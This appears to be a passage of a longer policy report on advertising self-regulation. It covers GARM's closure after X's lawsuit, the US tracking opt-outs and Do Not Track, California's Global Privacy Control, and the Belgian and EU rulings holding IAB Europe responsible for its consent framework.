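X sued the WFA, GARM and several advertisers on 6 August 2024, alleging that their boycott had cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Two days later, the WFA said that GARM, a non-profit initiative about five years old, would halt its activities because it could not afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*). No court had yet considered whether the complaint had merit.

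Some of GARM's members were among the world's richest companies, and X's suit eventually named firms including Mars, Nestlé, Shell and Lego. Together the members could surely have paid for GARM's lawyers, but each had a reason to let the others pay, and those X was suing had their own defence to fund. Advertisers also didn't need the alliance to keep avoiding X, as long as each made the decision alone.

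X added more defendants in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*. On 26 March 2026, the day KPPU fined the Indonesian lenders, Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed X's case with prejudice, so X cannot file the same claims again. She wrote that X "has not stated an antitrust injury", according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*.

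American law lets a private company sue over a cartel and collect three times its losses, but only if those losses come from the damage to competition, a requirement called antitrust injury. Losing customers isn't enough, because businesses often lose customers for lawful reasons. Boyle held that X had not met this requirement even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its advertising prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). She also considered whether the alleged conspiracy was meant to help rival social networks, and found that X had not shown that the conspiracy let them corner the market, according to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026).

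The ruling is a weaker endorsement of alliances like GARM than the result suggests, because Boyle didn't have to decide whether the advertisers had coordinated. She assumed that X's factual claims were true, as judges do at this stage, and found that they still did not amount to a case. A plaintiff that could show damage to competition might get further. A court also dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble against the WFA and several advertising companies, but without prejudice, partly because Rumble had sued in the wrong place, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

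The WFA and X settled on 29 July 2026, four months after the dismissal. The WFA agreed not to bring back GARM or set up a similar initiative, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026). X therefore obtained by agreement a commitment it had not won in court. In a joint statement, the WFA and X described themselves as "fully aligned" in believing that brand-safety innovation benefits everyone.

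### The Federal Trade Commission's conditions

Government agencies do not have to prove an antitrust injury of their own, so X's failure in court does not protect advertisers from them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce US competition law, acted while X's suit was still pending. In June 2025 it allowed Omnicom, one of the largest advertising groups, to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the combined company would not make agreements with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. Omnicom could still follow instructions from an individual client.

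The condition follows competition law's usual distinction between a decision one firm makes alone and a decision several firms make together. A single advertiser can avoid X for any reason, including politics. But the FTC focused on political viewpoints, which would be unusual in an ordinary merger case, and critics of the Trump administration could reasonably suspect that it was protecting friendly outlets. For anyone thinking of starting another GARM, the motive matters less than the risk that an agency might treat content standards as evidence of collusion.

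### Informal approval and the cost of a defence

OJK's informal approval gave the Indonesian lenders uncertain protection. OJK asked the association to act because its own power to set rates was doubtful, and for the same reason it had no clear regulation that the lenders could later show to KPPU. Other self-regulatory bodies are likely to face this problem, since an industry is most useful to regulators where they lack powers of their own. The Virtual Commodity Association had a similar problem with the CFTC.

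A written instruction in 2018 would have strengthened the defence but might not have settled the matter, because KPPU also objected that OJK had not actively supervised the cap. That standard would require a regulator to approve the cap, collect data on what lenders charged and revise it when it was wrong. OJK now does something close to this. Under such supervision the cap becomes the regulator's rule, and the association's main contribution is to have tried it out first.

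GARM had no regulator's approval to rely on, and the legal merits of its position could not save it, because the dismissal came more than 19 months after the alliance closed. Defending an antitrust case in the United States is expensive even for a defendant that wins, so a rich plaintiff with a weak claim can defeat an industry body with a small budget. The Indonesian lenders faced a public authority, and their association and most of the firms kept fighting together. They had more reason to, because each firm had a fine to overturn.

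A safer rule would also have been easier to write for GARM than for the Indonesian lenders. A price cap has to name a price, so lenders that adopt one together will always be exposed to cartel claims unless the state backs it. GARM could have published its definitions and left individual advertisers to talk to the platforms. That would have reduced the legal risk considerably, but it would also have given platforms much less reason to adopt the standards.

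## Online ad tracking in the United States: opt-outs, AdChoices and Do Not Track

GARM's standards covered the pages where ads appear, while other American industry bodies dealt with the data used to target ads. After people complained that companies were recording what they read and bought online, these bodies promised them a way to refuse.

### How ad networks follow people

A web page usually comes from several companies. The browser fetches an article from a newspaper and the ads beside it from an ad network, a company that places ads on many unrelated sites. With the ad, the network can send a cookie, a small file containing an ID number, which the browser stores and returns whenever it contacts that network again. A network with ads on a thousand sites can recognise the same browser on all of them and record what its user looks at there, without knowing the person's name.

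The FTC, which protects consumers as well as competition, explained this tracking in 2000 with an imaginary shopper, Joe Smith. Joe looks at golf bags on one site, searches for Hawaii on a travel site and browses golf books at an online shop. One ad network has ads on all three sites, and a week later it shows him an ad for golf holidays in Hawaii. Dixon (2007) reprints the example in *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a critical report for the advocacy group World Privacy Forum.

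For years, the ad industry let people refuse targeting through opt-out cookies. Users visited a web page and ticked the names of ad networks, and each selected network stored a cookie in their browser recording that choice. Users who cleared their cookies, perhaps to avoid tracking, also deleted their opt-outs, and the next network they encountered could give them a new ID number and start tracking them again.

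Users often lost their opt-outs by clearing their cookies. Dixon cites a comScore study of about 400,000 American users, which found that roughly 31% cleared their cookies in a given month. If the same 31% did so every month, 69% of opt-outs would last a year. If a different, random 31% did so each month, only about 1% would last (0.69^12). The true figure must lie between the two, and people who care enough to opt out are probably more likely than most to clear their cookies.

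### The Network Advertising Initiative

In spring 1999 the FTC invited ad networks to discuss regulating themselves. At an FTC workshop that November, eight of them, including DoubleClick, announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). They negotiated its principles with staff from the FTC and the Department of Commerce. Privacy groups had no part in the talks until seven senators objected in June 2000. The companies then invited some of these groups, which saw a draft only eight days before the FTC published the final text.

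The principles were stricter the more personal the data was. For anonymous browsing records, members had to make the websites they worked with disclose the tracking and offer an opt-out. A network needed a person's permission before attaching their name to browsing records it had already collected. Members could not use identifiable data about sensitive medical or financial matters, or about sexual behaviour, to build profiles. They also promised to let an outside body check their compliance or, if none was available within six months, to publish independent audits.

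The FTC's July 2000 report to Congress, *Online Profiling*, called the NAI's plan "a solid self-regulatory scheme" but still recommended a law. The NAI's members had over 90% of the industry by revenue and ads served, but only a law could bind the rest, as well as new companies and any members that left. Under the proposed law, companies that followed an approved code would have counted as complying.

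Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, arguing that the majority could not say who the missing 10% were or show that they were doing harm, and that the proposal would discourage industries from writing codes. The ten-firm example supports his argument about incentives. But Congress never passed the law, and most of the members left anyway.

The NAI had 12 members in November 2000, five a year later and two in both 2002 and 2003. From 2002 it also admitted associate members, which did not have to follow the principles, and by 2005 they outnumbered the full members. Dixon blames the fall on fading political pressure. The timing fits, but several early ad networks also closed or merged in the dot-com crash, so some members disappeared for other reasons. The member count may also understate the NAI's reach, since one large network could serve more ads than dozens of small ones. The NAI's failure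 to recruit new members is harder to excuse. At an industry conference in 2007, the consultant Alan Chapell estimated that at least 50 companies sold behavioural targeting and only about ten were full members.

The World Privacy Forum also tested the NAI's opt-out page on different computers, browsers and connections. On some standard set-ups, more than half of the opt-outs failed. Dixon gives no overall failure rate because the results varied so much, and the tests were too informal to support one. The NAI acknowledged that opt-out problems were the most common complaint. It blamed things outside its control, such as firewalls and browser settings, and said its staff fixed the vast majority of cases.

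Even a working opt-out had become less useful, because the NAI did not update its principles as tracking methods changed. Flash, the program that played most online video, could store its own tracking files outside the browser's cookie folder. The opt-out did not stop companies from tracking people with these files, and few people knew how to delete them.

The outside checker was TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Its public reports on the NAI became less informative over time:

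- From March 2002 it published the complaints it received. In the first month there were 30, all about opt-out cookies.
- From January 2003 it published only complaints it had resolved.
- From January 2005 it gave only a total, and that year it was itself an associate member of the NAI.
- From September 2006 it published nothing specific to the NAI.

Dixon found no public sign that TRUSTe had carried out the audits the principles called for. TRUSTe may have done more in private, but nobody outside could tell. For a year it was also a member of the body it was checking, so it was clearly checking itself.

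### Revival under renewed pressure

The FTC returned to the subject with a two-day meeting in November 2007, and the next month its staff proposed principles for behavioural advertising. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit group, welcomed them. In its comments, CDT (2008) pointed out that the NAI still let members target people using health information that did not identify them by name.

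The NAI revised its code in December 2008. Two months later the FTC published final guidelines, and Commissioner Jon Leibowitz warned that this could be the industry's "last clear chance" to show that self-regulation worked, according to CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*. Companies joined quickly, and *AdChoices?*, a Carnegie Mellon University study by Komanduri, Shay and colleagues (2011), records the growth from 2010.

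| Date | NAI members bound by its code |
|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 |
| Late 2001 | 5 |
| 2002 and 2003 | 2 |
| Mid-2007 | About 10 |
| January 2010 | 34 |
| February 2011 | 66 |

Membership was highest when the FTC was paying attention, which fits the fading-threat pattern. The NAI had also started to check its members itself. In its compliance report for 2010, it said the vast majority met their obligations, but admitted that some opt-outs had failed and that one member had used sensitive health information without permission. Another member had withdrawn. The FTC had warned in 2000 that members could leave, and the NAI still could not stop them.

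### The Digital Advertising Alliance and AdChoices

The NAI covered ad networks, but showing a targeted ad also involves advertisers, agencies and publishers. In 2009 several trade associations, including the NAI, formed what became the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA). Together they represented more than 5,000 companies, according to the *DAA Statement on DNT Browser Settings*. They published seven principles in July 2009 and launched the programme in October 2010. Komanduri and colleagues say the aim was to head off an FTC push for new legislation.

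The programme's most visible product was an icon. Few people read privacy policies, so the DAA required a link to an explanation on every page where companies collected or used data for behavioural ads. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Online Behavioral Advertising "Icon" Study*, which began in May 2009, had tested short phrases and symbols for this purpose. The industry chose one symbol in January 2010 and replaced it nine months later with a small triangle, usually shown beside the word "AdChoices". Clicking it led to information and an opt-out.

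Opting out did less to limit tracking than many people would assume. Under both the DAA's and the NAI's rules, a company had to stop showing a person ads based on their browsing, but it could still collect data for other purposes, such as measuring how many people saw an ad. The opt-out also did not apply on the company's own website.

The Council of Better Business Bureaus and the Direct Marketing Association enforced the DAA's principles. The Council was a national business group with long experience of handling complaints about advertising. The Association had helped found the DAA and represented companies that relied on consumer data. The FTC provided some outside backing. It could sue a company for deception if the company broke the principles, but only if it had publicly promised to follow them.

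### What researchers found when they tested it

In February and March 2011, Komanduri and colleagues checked how well the programme was working by opening the front page and three other pages on each of the 100 most popular American websites. They found ads that were probably behavioural, alongside tracking by NAI members, on 164 of these 400 pages. Only 57 of the 164 (35%) had the required notice, and on 12 of those the notice was a single link at the bottom of the page.

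The researchers could not tell for certain which ads were behavioural, but industry estimates put the share at about 80%. Even if a fifth of the pages needed no notice, compliance would have been only about 43%. The programme was five months old and compliance improved during the study, so the low figure reflects a slow start. Much of the progress came from advertisers such as Verizon, whose ads nearly always had the notice whichever network delivered them.

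The 66 NAI members did better on their own websites. All offered an opt-out and explained how they used the data. Only one said that it followed the DAA's principles, but 55 met every other notice requirement. The DAA's opt-out page, however, failed to set a cookie for AOL's ad network, one of the largest, in two of the three browsers tested in February. Opting out of one AOL network, Advertising.com, set a cookie that lasted 88 years, but opting out of every company at once set one for the same network that lasted two years, when the rules required five. AOL seems to have set two cookies, and the second overwrote the first.

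Working opt-outs were also hard to use. *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out* (2011), a Carnegie Mellon study of 45 people installing and using tools that limit behavioural ads, found serious usability flaws in all nine tools tested. About five people tried each tool, which is too few to estimate how often it fails in ordinary use but usually enough to reveal a confusing design. People struggled to understand the industry's opt-out pages, but the ad blockers and browser settings in the study also had serious flaws.

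People did not reliably understand what the icon was for. *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (2012) reports an online experiment in which 1,505 people saw ads with different icons and phrases while doing a task. Half remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the phrase shown with them. MediaPost reports that 45% thought "AdChoices" and a control phrase meant that advertising space was for sale. "Why did I get this ad?" conveyed the purpose better.

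In interviews with 48 people for *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012), participants were surprised to learn that advertisers used their browsing history, and they assumed that companies collected more data than they did. An honest, readable notice might have reassured some of them.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track is a single browser setting. When a user turns it on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sends, including requests to ad networks, so the user's choice reaches even companies the user has never heard of. The setting is not a cookie, so clearing cookies leaves it in place.

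But the signal only states a preference, and the company that receives it decides whether to comply. Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer and Arvind Narayanan, with Sid Stamm of Mozilla, wrote the original technical proposal. Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple added the setting to their browsers in 2011, and Google followed in November 2012. In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, set up a group to decide how the signal should work and what companies should do when they receive it.

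On 23 February 2012 the White House announced that companies delivering nearly 90% of behavioural ads had committed to act on Do Not Track, and that the FTC could take action against any that broke the commitment, according to a law firm's summary, *White House Releases Consumer Online Privacy Bill of Rights*. The companies would use the W3C's technology, according to a White House statement quoted by W3C (2012).

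The companies had agreed to something narrower, and the White House had announced the agreement before anyone had settled what it required. The computer scientist Ed Felten (2012) compared the two statements in an email to the W3C group the next morning. The DAA had said it would add browser signals to the ways people could express preferences "under the DAA Principles", which limited targeted ads but allowed much of the data collection to continue. Zaneis (2012), general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an online advertising trade association, replied that day that, contrary to news reports, the industry had not agreed to a "one click" button in the browser.

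### Defaults and the meaning of tracking

Three months later Microsoft said Internet Explorer 10, the next version of its browser, would turn on Do Not Track by default. The IAB's *“Do Not Track” Set to “On” By Default in Internet Explorer 10* (2012) called this a step backwards for consumer choice and warned that it would harm publishers who depended on advertising. In October the DAA said its members did not have to honour a signal that a browser sent automatically, because the browser maker had chosen it, not the user. Its two enforcers would not penalise companies for ignoring such a signal, according to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*. The leaders of the privacy caucus in Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, accused the DAA of putting "profits over privacy", according to The Next Web's *US Congress’ Privacy Caucus says DAA’s anti-‘Do Not Track’ stance*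 (2012).

The industry had a serious argument against turning Do Not Track on by default. If every copy of a browser sends the signal, companies can't tell from it what any particular user wants, and they have an excuse to ignore it. The W3C group accepted this. Its final text, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), says that an ordinary browser must leave the setting off until the user makes a choice. It makes an exception for a browser that someone picks for its privacy features, because that choice can itself express a preference.

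A weakness of this argument is that users did not choose the industry's default either, which was to track them unless they objected. In a 2009 survey cited by Komanduri and colleagues, most American adults said they did not want ads matched to their interests, even if companies kept them anonymous. If the survey is right, Microsoft's setting would have matched the wishes of more users than the industry's did.

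Defaults also affected how much money was at stake, because companies could afford to honour the signal when a few per cent of users sent it, but not when most did. Antivirus programs and other software had also begun switching it on. Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) explains that the DAA responded in 2013 by proposing to change what the signal meant. Under the proposal, a company receiving it could no longer keep the addresses of the pages someone had visited, but could still collect and use general conclusions such as "interested in travel". Anyone who wanted to stop targeted ads would also have to use the old opt-out cookies.

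In Joe Smith's case, the network would have to delete its record of which golf books he had looked at. It could keep recording that he liked golf and Hawaii and show him the same ad as before.

In 2012 the FTC had instead said it wanted a signal that applied to every company and stopped the collection of behavioural data for most purposes, whether or not the data was used for targeted ads. Mozilla, Apple and privacy advocates objected to the DAA's plan partly because it fell short of that. On 16 July 2013 the working group's co-chairs, Peter Swire and Matthias Schunter, rejected the plan as less protective of privacy than the industry's own earlier proposals. They kept an existing draft that told companies to avoid unique ID numbers where alternatives were "reasonably available". Industry members thought that wording was too vague to follow.

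The DAA left the group on 17 September 2013. In its letter, it complained that after more than two years the group had not agreed on a definition of tracking, on what harm it was trying to prevent or on what effect a user's choice should have. It also accused Swire of ignoring W3C procedure. Swire (2013), a law professor who was stepping down, replied the same day that the group had spent more time on the DAA's proposals than on anyone else's, and that he had explained his reasons in about 40 pages of decisions. He also wrote that he no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both sides would support.

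Mayer, one of the inventors of the signal, shared some of the DAA's complaints. He had already resigned, saying the group had no clear rules for making decisions. The DAA's member associations were also divided, and some stayed in the group, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*. But procedure was probably a secondary cause. The group worked by consensus, and the two sides disagreed about whether companies should stop collecting data or only stop using it to choose ads. Companies that earned money from the data could block agreement without losing anything, because no law would take effect if the talks failed.

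The W3C eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across sites that different parties control, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the site where the activity took place. By then, few companies were waiting for a definition. Twitter and some others had agreed to honour the signal, but a company that did so alone gave up revenue while its competitors kept tracking. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, saying too few companies had adopted the standard and it saw no sign that others planned to.

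### The industry's case

The industry defends its programmes by pointing to their reach. The DAA said in its letter that companies delivered more than a trillion ads a month with its icon, and that the programme had spread to 30 countries. The DAA had also extended its principles to mobile phones and offered browser add-ons that kept opt-outs in place when people cleared their cookies, which dealt with the best-known flaw in the cookie system. The IAB put the DAA's coverage at more than 90% of the industry, so partial coverage was a smaller problem than it had been for the NAI in 2002. No American law at the time gave people in every state as much as the DAA's programme did.

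Some evidence also suggests that people liked having more than an all-or-nothing choice. Google had a page where users could edit the interests it had recorded for them. Its lawyer Pablo Chavez reported in 2010 that for every user who opted out, about four changed their interests and stayed in, and about ten did nothing. Google took these figures, which put the opt-out rate at about 7%, to mean that users appreciated having control. But they cover only people who found the page, and doing nothing is weak evidence of approval.

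The last argument for self-regulation is flexibility. A code is quicker to change than a statute, and a law written in 2000 around banner ads and cookies might well have become outdated. Some members also went beyond the code. Of the 58 NAI members that explained in 2011 what opting out meant, 22 said they would collect no data or stop tracking the user, and the network AdBrite deleted the data it already had.

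The NAI's code also became outdated, since the NAI left it unchanged for eight years and revised it when the FTC returned to the issue. The DAA was quicker, but its flexibility also let it decide, within months of Microsoft's announcement, that a signal it had promised to act on did not count. The figure of a trillion icons a month measures how many ads displayed the notice, but it is little evidence of choice if most people don't know what the icon means.

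### Global Privacy Control

After the DAA left the W3C group, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said in *Ad Industry Association’s Withdrawal From Do Not Track Negotiations* that only legislation would work and that it was considering a California ballot measure. A different campaigner's ballot measure led California's legislature to pass the California Consumer Privacy Act in 2018. The Act gives people the right to tell a business not to sell their personal information, and voters later extended that right to sharing data for ads targeted across sites.

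The state first had to decide how people would use that right. *CCPA Opt-Out Icon Testing*, published on the state attorney general's website, compared several icons placed beside the words "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The words alone worked best, with 64% of people correctly predicting what clicking would do. The researchers advised against using any of the icons, apparently drawing on the experience of AdChoices.

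Clicking an opt-out link on every site is still tedious. In October 2020 a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers introduced Global Privacy Control, which revives the technical idea behind Do Not Track. The browser adds a short line to its requests to signal that the user does not want the site to sell or share their data. California's regulations already required businesses to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out.

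| | Opt-out cookie | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the choice is kept | In a cookie from each company | In a browser setting | In a browser setting or add-on |
| After the user clears cookies | Lost, unless an add-on restores it | Still there | Still there |
| Who must honour it | Members of the NAI or DAA | Companies that promised to | Businesses covered by the state's law |
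| What it stops | Ads based on browsing, and sometimes data collection | The two sides never agreed | Selling data, and sharing it for targeted ads |
| Who can punish a breach | The industry's enforcers, or the FTC for a broken promise | The FTC, for a broken promise | The attorney general and the state privacy agency |

Disagreement over what tracking meant had stopped the W3C group. Under the law, companies did not need to agree on a definition, because the legislature had defined the sale and sharing of data and set penalties, so the signal only had to communicate the user's choice.

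California has enforced this against well-known companies. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the attorney general's allegations that it had not told customers it was selling their data and had ignored Global Privacy Control. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. The fine was less than 0.01% of the company's annual sales of nearly $15 billion, so it alone would not deter a business that profits from the data. But both companies also had to change their practices. The NAI and the DAA could not have forced such changes on a company that chose to leave.

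Browser support was the opt-out signal's weak point. Chrome and Safari, which most Americans use, had no built-in setting for it, so their users had to find and install an add-on. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required such a setting because it also covered phone operating systems. He signed a narrower bill in October 2025, which requires browser makers to include a setting that is easy to find and use from 1 January 2027.

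The statute leaves the setting off until the user turns it on, the default the advertising industry argued for in 2012. It could still have a large effect, because people will be able to opt out once per browser instead of once per company. The statute covers browser makers but not operating systems, so it does little about tracking inside phone apps. A website can still record what people do on its own pages and use that to choose the ads it shows them there, as it could under the NAI's and DAA's codes.

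## Europe's advertising consent standard and the liability of its maker

The American opt-out programmes let companies track people by default, whereas companies in the European Union generally need a person's consent first. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018 and requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Online advertisers have mostly relied on either consent, which must be specific and informed, or "legitimate interests", which lets a company go ahead without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interest in privacy.

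Consent is awkward to collect when hundreds of companies may want to bid for one ad space, since most of them never deal directly with the website's visitors. IAB Europe, a non-profit trade association in Brussels for the online advertising industry, wrote the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) to address this. Its policies, technical specifications and contract terms let a website ask each visitor once and pass the answer to the companies involved. Firms join voluntarily and pay a fee. Google and Microsoft have had seats on IAB Europe's board.

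### One page visit

A reader who opens a news site for the first time may see a pop-up run by a company called a consent management platform. The pop-up lists the companies that want the reader's data, known as vendors, and their purposes, such as personalised ads. The reader can accept, refuse, or object to uses that vendors justify as legitimate interests. The vendors come from a register that IAB Europe updates every week. In October 2026 it contained 953 vendors, each with an ID number and a list of declared purposes (Rijo, 2026, *Global Vendor List*).

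The platform then encodes the answers in a short text called the TC String (Transparency and Consent String), which is roughly a row of yes-or-no answers, one for each purpose and one for each vendor. The platform saves the string in a cookie on the reader's device. When the browser contacts the platform's server, it also reveals its IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection.

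Next, the site offers its ad space in an automatic auction that finishes while the page loads. Many sites run these auctions with a protocol called OpenRTB. Companies that bid on behalf of thousands of advertisers receive information about the reader, which can include location, age, search history and recent purchases. They also receive the TC String and check it to see what the reader has allowed. If a pet food company's bid wins, its ad appears beside the news.

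Like Do Not Track, the string only communicates a choice, and it relies on the companies that receive it to respect that choice. It also relies on the consent platform to record the choice honestly, since a dishonest platform could write "yes" for a reader who had clicked "no".

### The Belgian decision of 2022

From 2019, campaigners and researchers in several countries complained to their data protection authorities about the framework. The Belgian authority led the case because IAB Europe has its only office in Belgium. On 2 February 2022, with the approval of the other European authorities concerned, the Belgian authority fined IAB Europe €250,000. It also gave the association two months to submit a plan for fixing the framework, with a penalty of €5,000 for each day it overran a deadline.

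The authority found that:

- IAB Europe was itself responsible for the data in TC Strings, but had no legal basis for using it.
- The pop-ups were too vague for people to understand what would happen to their data.
- IAB Europe did too little to make sure that the recorded choices were genuine.
- IAB Europe had not assessed the privacy risks, appointed a data protection officer or kept proper records of how the framework used data.

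The first finding meant that IAB Europe had no legal basis even for recording a refusal. A reader who refused everything still received a TC String, because the framework needed a record of that choice.

The fine was small for an industry of this size. If the 953 vendors on the 2026 list had shared it equally, each would have paid about €262. The orders were more serious. The Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022) lists among them a ban on relying on legitimate interests within the framework and strict vetting of participating firms. Hielke Hijmans, who chaired the panel that decided the case, said most people did not know that companies were selling their profiles many times a day.

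### How a standard-setter becomes a joint controller

The GDPR places most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Two or more organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. They must agree who carries out which duties and tell the public the main points of the agreement. People can enforce their rights against any of the joint controllers.

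IAB Europe argued that it was not a controller because it had written a standard, while other companies showed the pop-ups, created the strings and held the auctions. It also argued that the strings were not personal data for IAB Europe, since it could not see them or link one to an IP address. If a consent platform recorded choices unlawfully, IAB Europe said, the authority should pursue the platform.

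It is natural to think that the maker of a standard is not responsible for everyone who follows it, since the writer of a technical manual usually isn't. The Belgian court hearing the appeal was unsure enough to refer the question to the EU's highest court.

On 7 March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (Case C-604/22) that a trade body is a joint controller if, for its own purposes, it influences the use of personal data and so decides with its members why and how they use the data. The trade body does not need access to the data to be a joint controller.

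The court thought that IAB Europe probably met both parts of the test, but left the Belgian judges to check the facts. IAB Europe seemed to help decide why the data was processed, because the framework existed to help companies buy and sell ad space lawfully, which was IAB Europe's own aim as the industry's representative. It also seemed to help decide how, because its binding rules specified how platforms should record choices, what a TC String contained, and how companies should store and share it. IAB Europe could suspend a firm that broke the rules.

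But joint control of one step does not automatically extend to the next. IAB Europe could be responsible for the string without being responsible for the targeted ads that companies sold relying on it. The court relied on its earlier *Fashion ID* case, where a website operator and a social media company were joint controllers for only part of what happened to visitors' data.

IAB Europe objected in *CJEU Judgement of 7 March 2024 in TCF Case* (2024) that the court had misunderstood some facts. It said that companies could join the association without using the framework, as several had, and denied that it could demand data identifying individual users. More broadly, it argued that every standard-setter wants its standard to be useful to its market, and that if this counts as having a purpose of one's own, the ruling could discourage organisations from writing standards.

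The broader objection is stronger, since the first part of the test seems easy to meet. The second part is narrower, because an organisation that published a file format and let companies use it as they liked would have much less influence over "how" than IAB Europe, which wrote binding rules and could remove firms that ignored them.

### What survived in 2025

On 14 May 2025, the Market Court, a division of the Court of Appeal of Brussels (2025), annulled the 2022 decision because the authority had not properly investigated whether TC Strings were personal data or explained why it was entitled to lead the case. The court then decided the same questions itself and reached mostly the same answers.

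| The authority's position in 2022 | The Market Court's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|
| TC Strings are personal data | Agreed, after examining the evidence itself |
| IAB Europe is a joint controller of the data in TC Strings | Agreed |
| IAB Europe shares responsibility for what companies do in OpenRTB auctions | Rejected |
| IAB Europe had no legal basis and did not inform users | Agreed |
| IAB Europe did too little to prevent false consent | Agreed |
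| IAB Europe lacked a risk assessment, a data protection officer and full records | Agreed |
| A fine of €250,000 | Kept in full |

The strongest evidence against IAB Europe came from its own documents. It said it could not obtain identifying data, but its policies required consent platforms to keep records of consent and hand them over on request, and required vendors to supply any information it reasonably needed to check their compliance. IAB Europe had also described itself as the organisation that managed and governed the framework.

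The judges also criticized IAB Europe's checks. IAB Europe tested each consent platform's software once, before the platform started using it. This test could catch software that produced unreadable consent strings, but not a company that later falsified a person's choice. The policies mentioned that falsification was possible but did no more than prohibit it.

IAB Europe won on the issue in the third row of the table. The Market Court found that the authority had contradicted itself by treating IAB Europe in one passage as jointly responsible for data use connected with the auctions and saying in another that it was not a controller there. The complainants had limited their case to the consent framework, and no evidence showed that IAB Europe controlled what happened entirely within OpenRTB.

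IAB Europe thought the court should have reduced the fine, since by its count five of the six infringements depended on the wider responsibility that the court had rejected. It also argued that it could hardly have been negligent about a legal question that had to go to the EU's highest court. That is a reasonable point about the definition of a controller, but the negligence finding mainly concerned the risk of falsified choices, which IAB Europe had known about. The court judged the fine reasonable.

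Both sides claimed victory. IAB Europe (2025) said the court had confirmed its "limited role", while Amnesty International's *Brussels court ruling on tracking-based ads a major win* (2025) described the ruling as a judgment against the consent model behind most online ads. Johnny Ryan, one of the complainants, said the decision showed that the consent system "deceives hundreds of millions of Europeans", according to MediaPost's *IAB Europe Data Consent Framework Ruled Illegal By Belgian Court* (2025).

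The campaigners' reading goes too far, though it has some support. The court adopted the authority's list of infringements, which included criticism of vague consent, but its own reasoning about legality mainly concerned IAB Europe's handling of the string. It did not ban targeted advertising or the auctions, and it judged only version 2.0 of the framework, which IAB Europe had already replaced.

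### The framework in 2026

IAB Europe released version 2.2 of its consent standard in May 2023, while its appeal was still pending. Vendors now need consent to personalise ads or content and can no longer rely on legitimate interests. According to PPC Land, the new version also replaced legal text in the pop-ups with plainer descriptions and examples, and required sites to make it easier to withdraw consent. IAB Europe shut down a feature that let one set of choices apply across many websites, and strengthened its auditing of participants.

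The association made these changes without a binding deadline, because the Belgian authority had suspended the one it set when it approved the action plan in January 2023. The changes were not purely voluntary, though, since IAB Europe has said that some came from the action plan and that they responded to regulators' concerns.

On 7 January 2026 the Market Court annulled the authority's approval of that plan. IAB Europe (2026) reports that the plan covered changes outside the association's responsibility and that the authority approved it without hearing the association's views. The authority has to decide again on a narrower basis. Almost four years after the fine, IAB Europe had no approved plan to carry out, so the fine and the prospect of further orders had probably done more to change the framework than the orders themselves.

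The framework is still widely used. Google's *Publisher integration with the IAB Europe TCF* gives 1 March 2026 as the deadline for websites and consent platforms to adopt version 2.3, which makes it clearer whether a pop-up has shown the user a particular vendor. Version 2.4 applied to websites from 23 October 2026 and will apply to mobile and television apps from 23 February 2027, according to Cookiebot's *IAB Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF v2.4)*.

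### Answerable for its own powers

IAB Europe became answerable to the regulator for the design of its consent standard, including the standard's failure to guard against false consent, while companies went on using it. This does not fit any of the four ways a self-regulatory body usually ends. IAB Europe has not closed, become inactive or been absorbed by another organisation. The law has not displaced its standard either, since IAB Europe wrote it because of the GDPR.

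Holding the maker of a standard liable lets a regulator change an industry efficiently. A single order to IAB Europe can alter the consent pop-ups on thousands of websites, while pursuing every vendor separately would take hundreds of cases. Iesha White of Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, told Digiday that the ruling set a precedent for "greater accountability of industry standards organizations and self-regulatory frameworks".

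Enforcement powers can also expose an industry body to liability. Most voluntary codes have lacked binding rules, access to members' records and the right to suspend members, and the courts treated all of these as evidence of IAB Europe's responsibility. A body could reduce its exposure by giving up these powers, but its standard would then reassure regulators and customers much less. IAB Europe was in a particularly weak position because it had enough power to be responsible for the recorded choices but did not use that power to check whether they were genuine.

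IAB Europe has so far shown little sign of stopping work on standards because of its liability, and has released three versions of its framework since the 2022 decision. But its members need a way to show that they have consent, which gives them a strong reason to keep paying for the framework. An organisation whose members could manage without its standard might well close, as the advertisers' alliance GARM did when X sued it. IAB Europe's liability depends on the GDPR's broad definition of a controller, and a standard-setter would be safer under a law that put duties only on companies selling a product.

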